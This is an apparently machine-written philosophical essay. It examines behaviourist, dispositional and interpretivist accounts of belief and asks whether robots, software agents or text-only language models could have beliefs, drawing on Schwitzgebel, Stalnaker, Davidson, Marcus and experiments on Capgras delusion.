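# Behaviourist tests for belief in robots and language models

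## What behaviourists say belief is, and where they divide

Behaviourism about belief is the view that believing something consists only in having the right tendencies to outward behaviour, including speech. Someone who believes that a shop shuts at six, for example, will hurry to get there at a quarter to six and will tell a friend not to bother going at seven. If a person has all such tendencies, no further fact about their brain or stream of consciousness affects whether they believe it. The view was strongest in the middle of the twentieth century, and few philosophers now defend it in its pure form. It matters again because of robots and language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it), whose behaviour anyone can observe even though people disagree about whether they could be conscious. A robot moves about and handles objects, while a language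 model may only write, and behaviourists disagree about whether writing is enough for belief.

### One belief and its dispositions

Philosophers call these tendencies "dispositions". A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve if somebody tipped it into water. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, applied the idea to a stock philosophical example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge. If Joe believes this, he will say so if the subject comes up, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. He will draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house, and he will feel surprised if he opens the fridge and finds none. One could extend the list indefinitely, and no single disposition on it is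 necessary or sufficient for the belief.

All of this holds only "other things being equal". Joe may keep quiet about the beer because he is stingy, or because a gunman has forbidden him to mention it. Neither case counts against his believing the beer is there, because the failure is confined to odd circumstances. If the gunman left, Joe would behave like a believer again. But if Joe flatly denies having any beer when he is not lying, has understood the question and is under no outside pressure, he probably doesn't realise that it is there. One would then expect him to make other mistakes, such as walking to the shop for more. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule separates the excused failures from those that count against belief. People judge a failure by how far it is likely to spread and how much it matters.

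Sometimes there is no clear answer to whether someone believes something. Joe, for example, knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks that Budweiser is not a kind of beer. He has some of the dispositions that go with believing there is beer in the fridge and lacks others, so it isn't quite right to say either that he believes it or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing and thinks they are common, because self-deception, half-forgotten facts and gradual learning all produce them. Machines may well produce more cases of this kind.

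The "if" in these descriptions needs care. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, goes through the standard counterexamples to the idea that having a disposition just means that an if-then statement is true. In one of them, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and would put a protective coating on it the instant anyone struck it. The glass is fragile even though it would not break if struck. So a person or a machine can have a disposition that something else would always stop from showing.

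### Ryle and the interpreters

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of the philosophical view in 1949. The psychologist John B. Watson had proposed in 1913 that experiments should study what organisms do and leave consciousness out. Ryle was instead asking what people mean when they describe one another as knowing, believing or hoping. His answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* sets out at length, was that a word like "believe" stands for a many-track disposition, a proneness to do "not things of one unique kind, but things of lots of different kinds".

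Ryle also thought that motives and beliefs explain actions in the way that brittleness explains why a glass broke when a stone hit it. The stone hitting the glass was an event, but the brittleness was not a second event just before the breaking. On his view, saying that Joe went to the kitchen because he believed there was beer in the fridge places his walk in a larger pattern of things that Joe does and would do. It doesn't require a hidden episode that made him get up.

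Textbooks often compress the position into a formula. In Schlosser's version, a person believes that *p* if and only if that person is disposed to assert that *p* when asked about *p*. This is far too thin as an account of belief, and Schlosser offers it only as a starting point. The only disposition it mentions is a disposition to speak, so a behaviourist who stopped there would already favour attributing beliefs to language models.

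In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel imagines a thing made of solid balsa wood that would always act and react, outwardly, exactly like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Physics presumably forbids such a thing, but if it existed, a behaviourist would have to agree that it had that belief. Anyone who finds this absurd already suspects that the inner workings matter.

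Interpretivism, a close relative of behaviourism, holds that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour and surroundings attributes to it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who initially knows nothing about a stranger and has to work out what the stranger believes, wants and means, all at the same time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson allows this interpreter only facts about behaviour, whereas David Lewis, who took up the problem in 1974, allows every physical fact about the stranger, including the state of the brain. Lewis's interpreter could therefore examine the inside of a machine as well as its behaviour.

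Daniel Dennett, the other founding figure, held that a system is a believer in the full sense if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One objection is that thermometers would then count as believers. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report that Dennett and others reply that treating a system as a rational agent must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact, which isn't so for a thermometer. They see little more than a difference of emphasis between interpretivists like Dennett and those who define belief by dispositions to act. Both views consider only what an outside observer could in principle notice.

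### Beliefs need desires

The oldest difficulty for behaviourism is that a single belief does not dispose a person to any particular behaviour on its own. Believing that it will rain disposes a person to carry an umbrella only if that person wants to stay dry. Someone who likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home despite having the same belief. Likewise, someone who wants to stay dry will not carry an umbrella if they are sure it will be sunny. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this objection in 1957. If behaviourists aim to define "believes that it will rain" purely in terms of behaviour, they fail, because they have to mention a desire, and to define that desire they have to mention a belief.

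Assertions don't come straight from belief either, because they also depend on what the speaker wants. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that people answer questions because they want to help and believe that their words express what the other person wants to know. Liars say the opposite of what they believe, and actors say lines without believing them.

Behaviourists usually define belief and desire together, and Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions are still the standard ones. An agent desires that *P* if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make *P* true if its beliefs were true. It believes that *P* if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if *P* and its other beliefs were true. For example, Ann picks up an umbrella on her way out. This would tend to satisfy her desires if rain is coming and she wants to stay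 dry, but also if the sun is fierce and she wants shade, or if she has promised to return the umbrella to a neighbour. A single act fits many pairs of belief and desire, and only more behaviour narrows the choice, such as Ann bringing in the washing, remarking on the clouds, and putting the umbrella back when she hears a better forecast.

Each of Stalnaker's definitions still uses the other's word, and a strict behaviourist will want both words gone. Schlosser thinks that this is possible, by a technique that philosophers normally associate with a rival theory, functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles. His own example is pain; for rain it would go roughly as follows. Let R(x₁, x₂) say that x₁ tends to arise from dark clouds and bad forecasts, that x₂ tends to arise from past soakings, and that x₁ and x₂ together tend to produce umbrella-carrying. Then:

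S believes that it will rain if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ (R(x₁, x₂) and S is in x₁).

In words, S has some pair of internal states that play these two parts, and is in the one that clouds and forecasts cause. Neither "belief" nor "desire" appears on the right-hand side. A serious version would need many more states and links. The drawback for behaviourists is that the definition now refers to something inside S, though it does not matter what that is made of. Schlosser thinks behaviourists can accept this, since dispositions have some physical basis anyway. He rejects behaviourism for other reasons, including that it cannot account for inner speech and mental imagery.

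Under Stalnaker's definitions, a believer must have goals and be able to act in ways that serve them well or badly. Its actions across many situations must also fit together as those of a roughly rational agent, so no one can test for a single belief in a creature that has no others. Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, objects to the demand for rationality. He finds it conceivable that a madman could have beliefs that play no sensible part in the madman's actions, and thinks that an account like Stalnaker's rules this out. This is a real problem for the account, though perhaps a smaller one for those who want to test machines, because a machine with beliefs of that kind would give an observer no evidence of them.

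The demand for goals is the difficult one to apply to a language model. When a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the answer is evidence of a belief about France only if something in the model functions as a desire to answer correctly. If the model were aiming to say what a confused tourist would say, the same answer would be evidence of a belief about tourists.

### Which behaviour counts

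Stalnaker's definitions leave open what counts as acting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read "act" as including verbal behaviour, and conclude that a range of artificial systems could have beliefs on this kind of theory. Someone else might read it as meaning only bodily action. Schwitzgebel writes in *Superficialism about Belief* that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in a world shared with others, robots might believe, but a purely text-based language model never could. If linguistic dispositions are enough (tendencies to assert, deny, infer and answer in words), language models might believe too, perhaps only if they can pass a sufficiently rigorous Turing test, in which an interrogator using text alone tries to tell a machine from a human. He adds that behaviourist forms of interpretivism divide in the same way.

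Both readings have something in their favour. Many beliefs hardly show except in words. For example, it is difficult to think of anything a person might do, apart from speaking, writing or pointing at a chart, that would reveal a belief that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. On the other hand, saying something takes little effort, and people regularly trust what someone does over what they say.

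The "never" in Schwitzgebel's first alternative may look too strong, since a completely paralysed person cannot walk to the fridge either, and nobody concludes that paralysed people have no beliefs. Behaviourists usually reply that the person is disposed to move *if able*, and that the paralysis is an excusing condition like Joe's gunman. It seems doubtful that a text-only model can be excused in the same way. Someone cured of paralysis is still the same person, and then gets up and fetches the beer. The model has no blocked limb to free, and an engineer who connected it to a robot's arms would be building a new system, whose dispositions would depend heavily on how the engineer connected it. Someone who thinks the new system is the old one with its impediment removed will disagree, and the behaviourist's definitions don't settle the matter.

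A theorist also doesn't have to choose one reading outright. Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary for belief, and that believers match a cluster of dispositions to a greater or lesser degree. A model with all the linguistic dispositions and none of the bodily ones could then be an in-between case, and could come closer to clear belief about the periodic table than about the beer in the fridge.

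### Leaving consciousness out

Schwitzgebel's view, which he calls liberal dispositionalism, is not purely behaviourist. It holds that belief consists in dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences, and to enter further cognitive states such as new conclusions and intentions. Joe's surprise at the empty shelf is as much a part of his belief as his walk to the fridge. Schwitzgebel asks what we would say of a person who outwardly shunned plaid dungarees while inwardly delighting in them, or who experienced only the sound of a trumpet on seeing them. He expects most people would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous. His reason for including experience is practical. People ascribe beliefs to one another partly because they care about each other's inner lives. It follows that a machine with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer, however closely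 its behaviour matched a believer's.

Others disagree with Schwitzgebel in opposite directions. Smithies defines belief as feeling convinced of something, or being disposed to feel convinced of it, and leaves behaviour out of the definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if intelligent aliens made contact, people could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive about how people would talk, but it is harder to say whether they would be using the words strictly. Schwitzgebel himself has no strong objection to a behaviourist notion of belief if it proves useful.

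Schwitzgebel uses the term "belief*", with an asterisk. A system has a belief* that *P* if it has the behavioural dispositions of a believer, along with the cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for belief* in a language model, mainly about consistent answers and sound inferences, and he also applies the term to a nursing robot that has to find a patient's pills. He expects people to gradually drop the asterisk, so that the meaning of "belief" itself changes.

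David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, uses a similar device. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that these models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if one can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new word, because most philosophers deny that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, has one about the layout of the flat if it carries a map. Belief* is harder to have, since a Roomba cannot tell anyone where the sofa is or draw many conclusions from the sofa's location.

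Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that systems qualify for quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires too easily. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet talking to a current model seems to him different in kind. He complains that using the same vocabulary for both avoids the most important question, whether the model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. He also doubts that a model's quasi-beliefs deserve a psychological name when a user can invert them by telling the model to play a villain.

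The complaint that a prompt can easily overturn a model's answers is about behaviour, which a behavioural test can measure. A model that gave way at once would fail Schwitzgebel's requirement that its dispositions be relatively stable. The complaint that the question of actual belief has been lost matters only to someone who thinks, as behaviourists do not, that there is more to belief than behaviour.

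Those who want more than behaviour have a reason for caution with language models. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on how to assess machines for consciousness, contrasts them with animals. A language model learned to talk by imitating people who have beliefs and feelings, so its fluency may come from imitation rather than from beliefs of its own, whereas nobody supposes that an animal in apparent pain learned its cries by copying other creatures in pain. This weakens the case for belief if behaviour is only evidence of it, but not if belief consists in behaviour, because on that view it does not matter how a system acquired its dispositions.

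Describing a model in terms of belief can be useful without settling whether it really believes anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether the beliefs elicited from a model predict its choices in one-off decision problems. Such descriptions were not much use for early models, but highly capable models were coherent enough for them to predict behaviour well. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

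### Three kinds of machine

A text-only model takes in text, produces text, and operates no tools or machinery, so it affects the world only through people who read what it writes.

A robot has sensors and moving parts in the same space as the people around it. It may also contain a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Google's PaLM-E as an example of a language model controlling a mobile machine.

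A software agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, files or code, so its outputs have effects beyond the conversation. It can do more than talk, since it can delete a file as well as write about deleting one, but it has no body. Schwitzgebel's two alternatives do not settle how to classify it.

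## When speech and bodily action come apart in people and animals

Joe says there is beer in the fridge and walks to the fridge when he wants one, so we don't need to decide whether his words or his walking matter more to his belief. That decision is unavoidable for some people and animals, and philosophers argued about these cases long before language models existed. The arguments bear on whether a believer must be able to act with a body.

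### Juliet and her students

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and will defend it sincerely and at length. Her unguarded reactions contradict this view. On the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A clever remark from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, and this affects her marking and the way she runs discussions. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is able. She may know this and try to correct it, though her attempts are sometimes condescending.

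An intellectualist about belief would say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, because sincere endorsement on reflection is enough for belief, or nearly enough. Saul Kripke's "disquotational principle" has the same consequence. According to the principle, if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then that speaker believes that p. On the rival view, which *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) calls pragmatic, a person must also live accordingly, so Juliet does not fully believe what she says.

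Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler defend the intellectualist answer. They hold that belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and that habits and automatic reactions come from something else, which Gendler calls "alief". In her terms, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. This works well for another example, from *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. A visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon says sincerely that it will bear her weight, but trembles and sweats all the way across. It seems natural to say that she believes the bridge is safe and is frightened anyway. However, her most important action, walking onto the bridge, agrees with her words. Juliet's reactions affect whom she hires and what marks she gives, so they are harder to discount than the visitor's trembling.

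Zimmerman also appeals to how people criticise one another. Ben, for example, reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, then drives towards it two mornings in a row. Calling Ben ignorant or arguing with him about the bridge would be out of place, which suggests that he doesn't believe it is open. Schwitzgebel replies that some such criticism is appropriate. Ben can reproach himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open, and a passenger can remind him of the email. Similarly, one can praise Juliet for how she weighed the research, but not for deep egalitarian convictions.

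Other philosophers have said that a person like Juliet lacks the belief she professes, that she holds both it and its opposite, or that she shifts between the two. The last view doesn't fit another of Schwitzgebel's characters, a graduate student called Daniel, who says passionately that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors. He can say this to a housekeeper in a condescending tone, showing both tendencies at once.

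Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it. He compares her to a computer that rarely crashes except after a print job. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but he should tell a friend who needs to print a dissertation that it isn't. Similarly, someone who only wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can be told that she believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class should get a different answer. A careful description of Juliet would cover what she tends to do in which circumstances.

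Schwitzgebel supports this verdict with an argument about excuses such as Joe's gunman. If every failure to fit the pattern of a belief had an excuse, we could ascribe any belief to anybody. His rough rule is to reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation useless. With excuses limited, some people will fit part of the pattern and have no excuse for the missing part. He thinks functionalists and interpretivists must accept such cases too, since a state can partly fill a causal role and behaviour can partly fit an interpretation.

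His later argument for the pragmatic view gives a different, moral reason for preferring one use of the word "belief". He thinks the facts about Daniel leave open how to describe him, and that people should use the word in the way that directs attention to how they live and encourages them to examine themselves. An intellectualist could agree that Daniel ought to examine himself and still say that he has the belief.

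Much of the behaviour that counts against Juliet, such as marks, comments on essays and offhand remarks, can be text, and so isn't bodily action in the sense that matters for robots. A tutor who taught only by correspondence could write fine essays on equality and still mark down everyone with a certain kind of surname. The case therefore gives good grounds for wanting more evidence of belief than avowal, but that evidence doesn't have to include bodily movement.

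### What ordinary people say about Don

Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, tested how people without philosophical training ascribe belief when what someone says conflicts with what they do. They used stories about Capgras syndrome, a rare disorder in which patients say an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Typical patients go on living with the supposed impostor and do not call the police. Many philosophers had concluded that the delusion is not an ordinary belief, because patients act on it so little.

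In the first experiment, 121 people in the United States read about Don, who suffers a brain injury and afterwards tells friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he still eats with her, goes to the cinema with her and shares her bed, and in the other he refuses to. Whichever version they read, between 90 and 100 per cent of participants said that Don believes, or on some level thinks, that she is an impostor, and the difference in his behaviour had no significant effect on their answers.

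The next experiment, with 202 participants, again had Don living with Katherine but varied how often he called her an impostor. Each participant rated only one statement about him, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don thinks Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don believes Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
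| Don thinks Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| Don believes Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |

The ratings of 0.19 and −0.35 did not differ significantly from neutral. People went by Don's conduct when he spoke once but mostly by his words when he spoke daily, although he did nothing else differently. In a third experiment, 55 people rated both statements. Those asked what Don "thinks" agreed on average both that he thinks she is an impostor (1.63) and that he thinks she is his wife (0.70).

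In case participants had chosen "believes" only for want of a better word, Rose and colleagues offered 137 people alternatives. Ninety per cent preferred "at least on some level thinks" to "is just imagining", but only 63 per cent preferred "actually believes" to "just imagines". They conclude that people see these delusions as stereotypical beliefs, which seems strong, given that more than a third chose "just imagines" in the second comparison. A last experiment, with 120 people, showed that the effect of repetition does not depend on delusion. This time, Don tells his boss that the boss is a spy. Saying it daily instead of once raised agreement that he believes it from 3.53 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when Don had a psychiatric disorder, and from 3.37 to 4.27 when he just loved mystery novels.

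Three years later, a much larger follow-up by Rose, Machery and colleagues, *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, confirmed the main finding. They gave versions of the first story to 5,788 people in 22 countries and analysed the answers of the 5,554 who passed a comprehension check. When Don shunned Katherine, 91 per cent said he believed she was an impostor. When he lived with her as before, 80 per cent still said so. In Iran and in one Chinese sample, from Guangzhou, the share in this second condition was not reliably above half.

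Rose and colleagues propose that people judge belief first by sincere assertion and consider conduct only if there is no such assertion. The earlier experiment fits this badly, because a single assertion there did not outweigh Don's conduct. Perhaps participants doubted that he meant a remark he never repeated. Either way, they seem to have been persuaded by a settled tendency to assert something, which is closer to a disposition than a single utterance is.

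The results are less of a problem for Schwitzgebel than they may appear. The larger study allowed only "believes" and "does not believe", so participants could not answer that Don was in between. It used one story and left implicit racism for future work. The participants were also judging a human being, whom they had little reason to suspect of merely producing the words. Still, the studies show that the pragmatic view is not simply common sense, and that someone who gives great weight to linguistic dispositions is using "believe" in a familiar way.

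### The dog and the oak tree

Dogs act but make no assertions, and the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus therefore thought that philosophers were wrong to tie belief to sentences. Her 1990 paper *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* starts from the widely shared view that beliefs, together with desires, needs and circumstances, help to explain action. She proposed that to believe something is to be disposed, in the right circumstances, to act as if it were so. The object of the belief is then a possible state of affairs, such as there being water ahead, and a creature can believe it without having words for it. In one of her examples, a thirsty man and his dog are stranded in a desert, and both hurry towards a mirage. She saw no good reason to credit only the man with the belief that there was something to drink.

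Marcus treats assertion as one more thing a believer does. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies this view to patients like Don. It treats the question "Are delusions beliefs?" as unhelpful and proposes asking instead whether a patient genuinely believes what her verbal actions express. Marcus even denied that sincere assent to a sentence is always accompanied by a belief. A pupil may assent to "3 × 17 is 61", but Marcus held that no possible state of affairs corresponds to that sentence, so the pupil has nothing to believe. This part of her theory was notorious, but one can accept what she says about the dog without accepting it.

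"Rational Animals", a 1982 essay by Davidson reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), argues that only creatures with language have beliefs. It begins with a story from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this, and it paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

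Davidson asks what exactly the dog thinks, since the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she may not know how old the tree is. With the dog, Davidson cannot see what would make one description of its belief right and the other wrong. He also doubts that the dog could think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. Marcus can answer part of this. If belief relates the dog to a state of affairs and not to a sentence, it does not matter that no particular sentence fits.

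Davidson concedes that these points suggest only that there cannot be much thought without language. His main argument is that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. He supports the first claim with an example of surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds none. A noise might startle him without his thinking anything, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice that his belief was false, and so have a belief about a belief. He thinks no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this.

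To have the concept of belief, then, one needs the idea of a world that is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks. People who talk to each other have that idea, since they can only disagree if they are talking about the same things. Davidson admits that he cannot prove there is no other way to get it, so he offers an analogy. A man bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but not its distance. If he could move, he could sight the object from two places and work out how far away it was. Two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other provide two such positions, and language is the baseline between them.

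People successfully predict what dogs will do by crediting them with beliefs. Davidson replies that someone who knew no engineering might do the same with a heat-seeking missile. They might have no better way to explain its movements, but they would still be wrong to think it believed anything. He grants that animals are far more like people than missiles are.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that a creature could grasp the idea of error without language. Suppose someone takes a shape on a hillside for a man, then walks closer and sees only a small withered tree. Since men don't turn into trees, the walker has to give up one of the beliefs, and so has a use for the idea of having been mistaken. Both viewpoints belong to the walker at different times, and nobody else has said anything. Ludwig adds that a creature might also recognise, without a shared language, that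 another creature sees things differently.

"The concept of belief" can be read in several ways. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies considers three, drawing on evidence from developmental psychology: the understanding of other minds that psychologists test for in children, a less demanding grasp of objective reality, and an intermediate ability to attribute mental states. Children usually talk for a year or more before they reliably pass the standard tests of whether they understand that another person can be wrong. The most demanding reading would therefore imply that a talkative three-year-old believes nothing, which seems odd.

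The philosopher Donald Weiss invented a case that is harder for Davidson to answer. A creature called Arthur hatches on Earth, alone, and never meets anyone. He has learned to soften metal in a fire and hammer it flat. One day a new metal stays hard. Arthur tries again more slowly, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he has beliefs. But Arthur has no language, so Davidson has to say that he was not surprised, however well the word seems to fit. Most people will find this hard to accept, and a behaviourist has particular reason to reject it, since Arthur behaves just as one would expect a surprised person to.

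Despite its emphasis on language, Davidson's theory does not favour text-only models over dogs, because it also requires his two speakers to be dealing with the same objects. He discussed how this requirement applies to computers in a later essay, "Turing's Test". A dog deals with objects but has no language, while a text-only model produces language without handling or seeing anything.

### Belief and opinion

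Dennett distinguishes opinions from beliefs, while most of this debate uses one word for both. *If you want my opinion* (2007) explains that an opinion, in his sense, is a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence. Social pressure often produces opinions. Somebody asks what you think, and you stop deliberating, find words for a half-formed thought and commit yourself to them. Animals manage without forming opinions, and so do people for much of the day. Beliefs, for Dennett, are more basic dispositions, which a dog can have. He holds that much of what children learn to expect of the world never takes a form anything like a proposition.

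On Dennett's account, Malcolm's dog has a belief about the cat but no opinion. Juliet has a firm opinion that the races are equal, but her beliefs are mixed. This resolves some of the disagreement over Juliet, because the intellectualist is describing her opinion and the pragmatist is describing the rest of her dispositions. They still disagree about which should be called belief, and the experiments about Don suggest that ordinary speakers often use the word for what Dennett calls opinion.

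If a text-only model had beliefs or opinions in Dennett's sense, they would presumably be opinions, since it produces sentences and has no practical life apart from them. This would be strange on Dennett's account, because a person's opinion usually puts into words something that already guided them vaguely, and then guides them further. An opinion is also a commitment, and a speaker who drops a sentence as soon as someone questions it has hardly committed to it.

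### Thinkers who cannot move

Schwitzgebel distinguishes behaviour that is absent for a reason, such as paralysis, from behaviour that is inexplicably absent. He thinks most people will readily ascribe belief in the first case if the person has the relevant conscious experiences. He expects intuitions to collapse or diverge about someone who feels passionately sure of something but is never inclined to say it or act on it, though nothing prevents them.

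A blocked disposition, like that of the sorcerer's glass, is different from a missing one. A piano with a locked lid and a piano with no strings are both silent. If somebody unlocks the lid, the first piano will sound as it would have sounded all along. The second needs strings, and its sound will depend on which ones somebody chooses. Both pianos would play if somebody did something to them, but only the locked one already has the disposition to play.

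Discussions of paralysis usually assume a person who could once walk and still knows how. Someone paralysed from birth has never learned to reach for a glass, and would have to learn it from the beginning even if surgeons repaired her nerves. Yet nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about the glass in front of her, particularly if she can spell out "there is water in it" by moving her eyes. A behaviourist who requires bodily action could count the eye movements, but the requirement would then be very weak, because the body would be doing little except passing on words.

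In *Mental Reality*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson treats all the main candidates for mental phenomena as being in the head. He illustrates how far one can take this idea with the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, with feelings, thoughts and a keen interest in the local weather. They may believe that rain is coming and hope that it isn't. They cannot make a sound or any movement, even of the eyes, and never could, because they lack the means. As Strawson describes them, they have no dispositions to behave at all. He considers the description coherent and concludes that a mind needs no connection with behaviour.

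Schwitzgebel mentions the Weather Watchers together with paralysis, as a case where the absence of behaviour is excused. That seems a little generous, since a Weather Watcher, like the piano without strings, has no ability to act that something could be blocking. People will call it a believer because Strawson stipulates that it is conscious and so can be disappointed when the rain arrives. Liberal dispositionalists can count that disappointment as part of the belief, but strict behaviourists can't, so they have to say either that Weather Watchers believe nothing or that the story makes no sense.

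### Whether a text-only model has the same excuse

Someone who wants to credit text-only models with beliefs may compare their lack of a body to paralysis. How well the comparison holds depends on how an engineer would connect the model to a body. Suppose the engineer attaches a robot that carries out any clear written instruction. The model outputs "open the fridge and take a bottle from the top shelf", and the robot does so. Nobody has altered the model, so it already had the disposition it contributed, but this was a disposition to produce suitable sentences, which nobody disputed. The robot supplied the seeing, reaching and gripping.

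Suppose instead that the engineer trains the model further, on camera images and motor commands, until it can guide a mechanical arm itself. The new system has a real bodily skill, but it acquired that skill through the further training. The new skill does not show that the old model already had it and was prevented from using it.

Schwitzgebel's rule about excuses also applies here. If an engineer built a robot that could read maps, it could follow a road atlas to Leeds, but nobody would conclude that the atlas has beliefs about Leeds. An excuse that works for the atlas works for anything that contains information. A model contributes far more than an atlas, since it can order the steps and produce a new route when told that a road is shut. This makes the excuse more plausible for the model, but only because of what the model can do in words.

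Brain implants are the best example for the other side. Engineers have connected the brains of paralysed people to robot arms, and both the software and the person need training before the arm goes where it should. Nobody thinks that a woman with such an implant acquired her beliefs about the coffee in front of her during that training. So a belief is not always new just because acting on it required further training. But the woman already wanted the coffee, and the arm gave her a way to get it. It is much less clear that a text-only model has any desire that a fetched beer would satisfy. The engineer who sets the robot's task may be supplying the goal as well as the arm, and under Stalnaker's definitions a believer must have goals of its own.

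The missing-body excuse is therefore a poor reason to credit a text-only model with bodily dispositions. Whether the model needs them to have beliefs is a separate question, and the cases give little support to a rule that every believer needs them. Juliet's conduct discredits her stated beliefs, but the correspondence tutor's conduct would discredit the tutor's stated beliefs too. If Davidson is wrong about Malcolm's dog, action without speech can be enough for some beliefs, but that does not show that all beliefs require action. The woman who spells with her eyes clearly has beliefs, though she has hardly any bodily dispositions.

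The cases support requiring bodily dispositions only to the extent that a particular belief involves them. A text-only model's lack of such dispositions counts against its believing that there is beer in a fridge, but counts much less against its having beliefs about the order of the chemical elements, which involve few of them. Requiring a body for every belief would take another argument. Davidson's example of the two speakers suggests that words may not be about beer or chemical elements at all unless the speaker has interacted with such things.

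## Whether text alone can connect a speaker to the world

Some philosophers think it matters less that a text-only model lacks a body than that it has never seen a glass, or anything else its words seem to describe. The paralysed woman who spells with her eyes, by contrast, can see the glass of water she is spelling about. These philosophers argue that without some contact with glasses, nothing makes the word "glass" in the model's output refer to them.

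Whether a language model's words mean anything is a different question from whether the model believes what they say. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give an example of a machine that produces meaningful sentences but has no beliefs. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" on the copy still refers to the poet. It is harder to see how a text-only model could have beliefs if its words meant nothing. Its only dispositions are linguistic, and if its sentences were meaningless, it could not be disposed to assert anything.

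### What the interrogator cannot see

Davidson argued in "Turing's Test", a 1990 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), that nobody can tell from text alone whether a machine thinks. In his simplified version of Turing's set-up, the interrogator questions a single hidden object, rather than comparing a machine with a person, and has to decide whether it is thinking. The object answers English questions in good English. The interrogator knows that it produces the answers itself, but knows nothing else about it physically.

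The argument starts from the fact that the interrogator has only words as evidence. The object therefore counts as thinking only if it means something by them, and the interrogator can tell that it does only by working out what it means. One can usually see that a stranger on a bus is a thinking being without knowing any of the stranger's thoughts, but an interrogator at a terminal cannot see the object.

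Davidson's next premise is that knowing what a speaker means requires knowing how the speaker's words are connected with things and events. Correct grammar and sensible answers don't reveal that connection. They would be an incredible accident unless somebody's knowledge of English and of the world lay behind them, but that somebody could be the programmer, who understands the words and has given the machine only connections between words.

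An interrogator can ordinarily discover how a speaker's words connect to the world in two ways. If the interrogator can see that the speaker is human, he or she can reasonably infer that the speaker learned the words in the usual way, among the things they stand for. Otherwise, the interrogator can watch the speaker deal with things they can both observe, and note which things prompt which words. An interrogator at a terminal can use neither method, so Davidson concludes that the test cannot show whether the object thinks.

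Davidson objects that the Turing test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". Unlike most critics of the test, he accepts outward behaviour as evidence, but he wants the interrogator to see the object and check, for example, whether it mentions a dog when someone leads one into the room. A behaviourist can accept this objection, but it shows only that the interrogator lacks evidence. The object might still mean something that the interrogator has no way of discovering.

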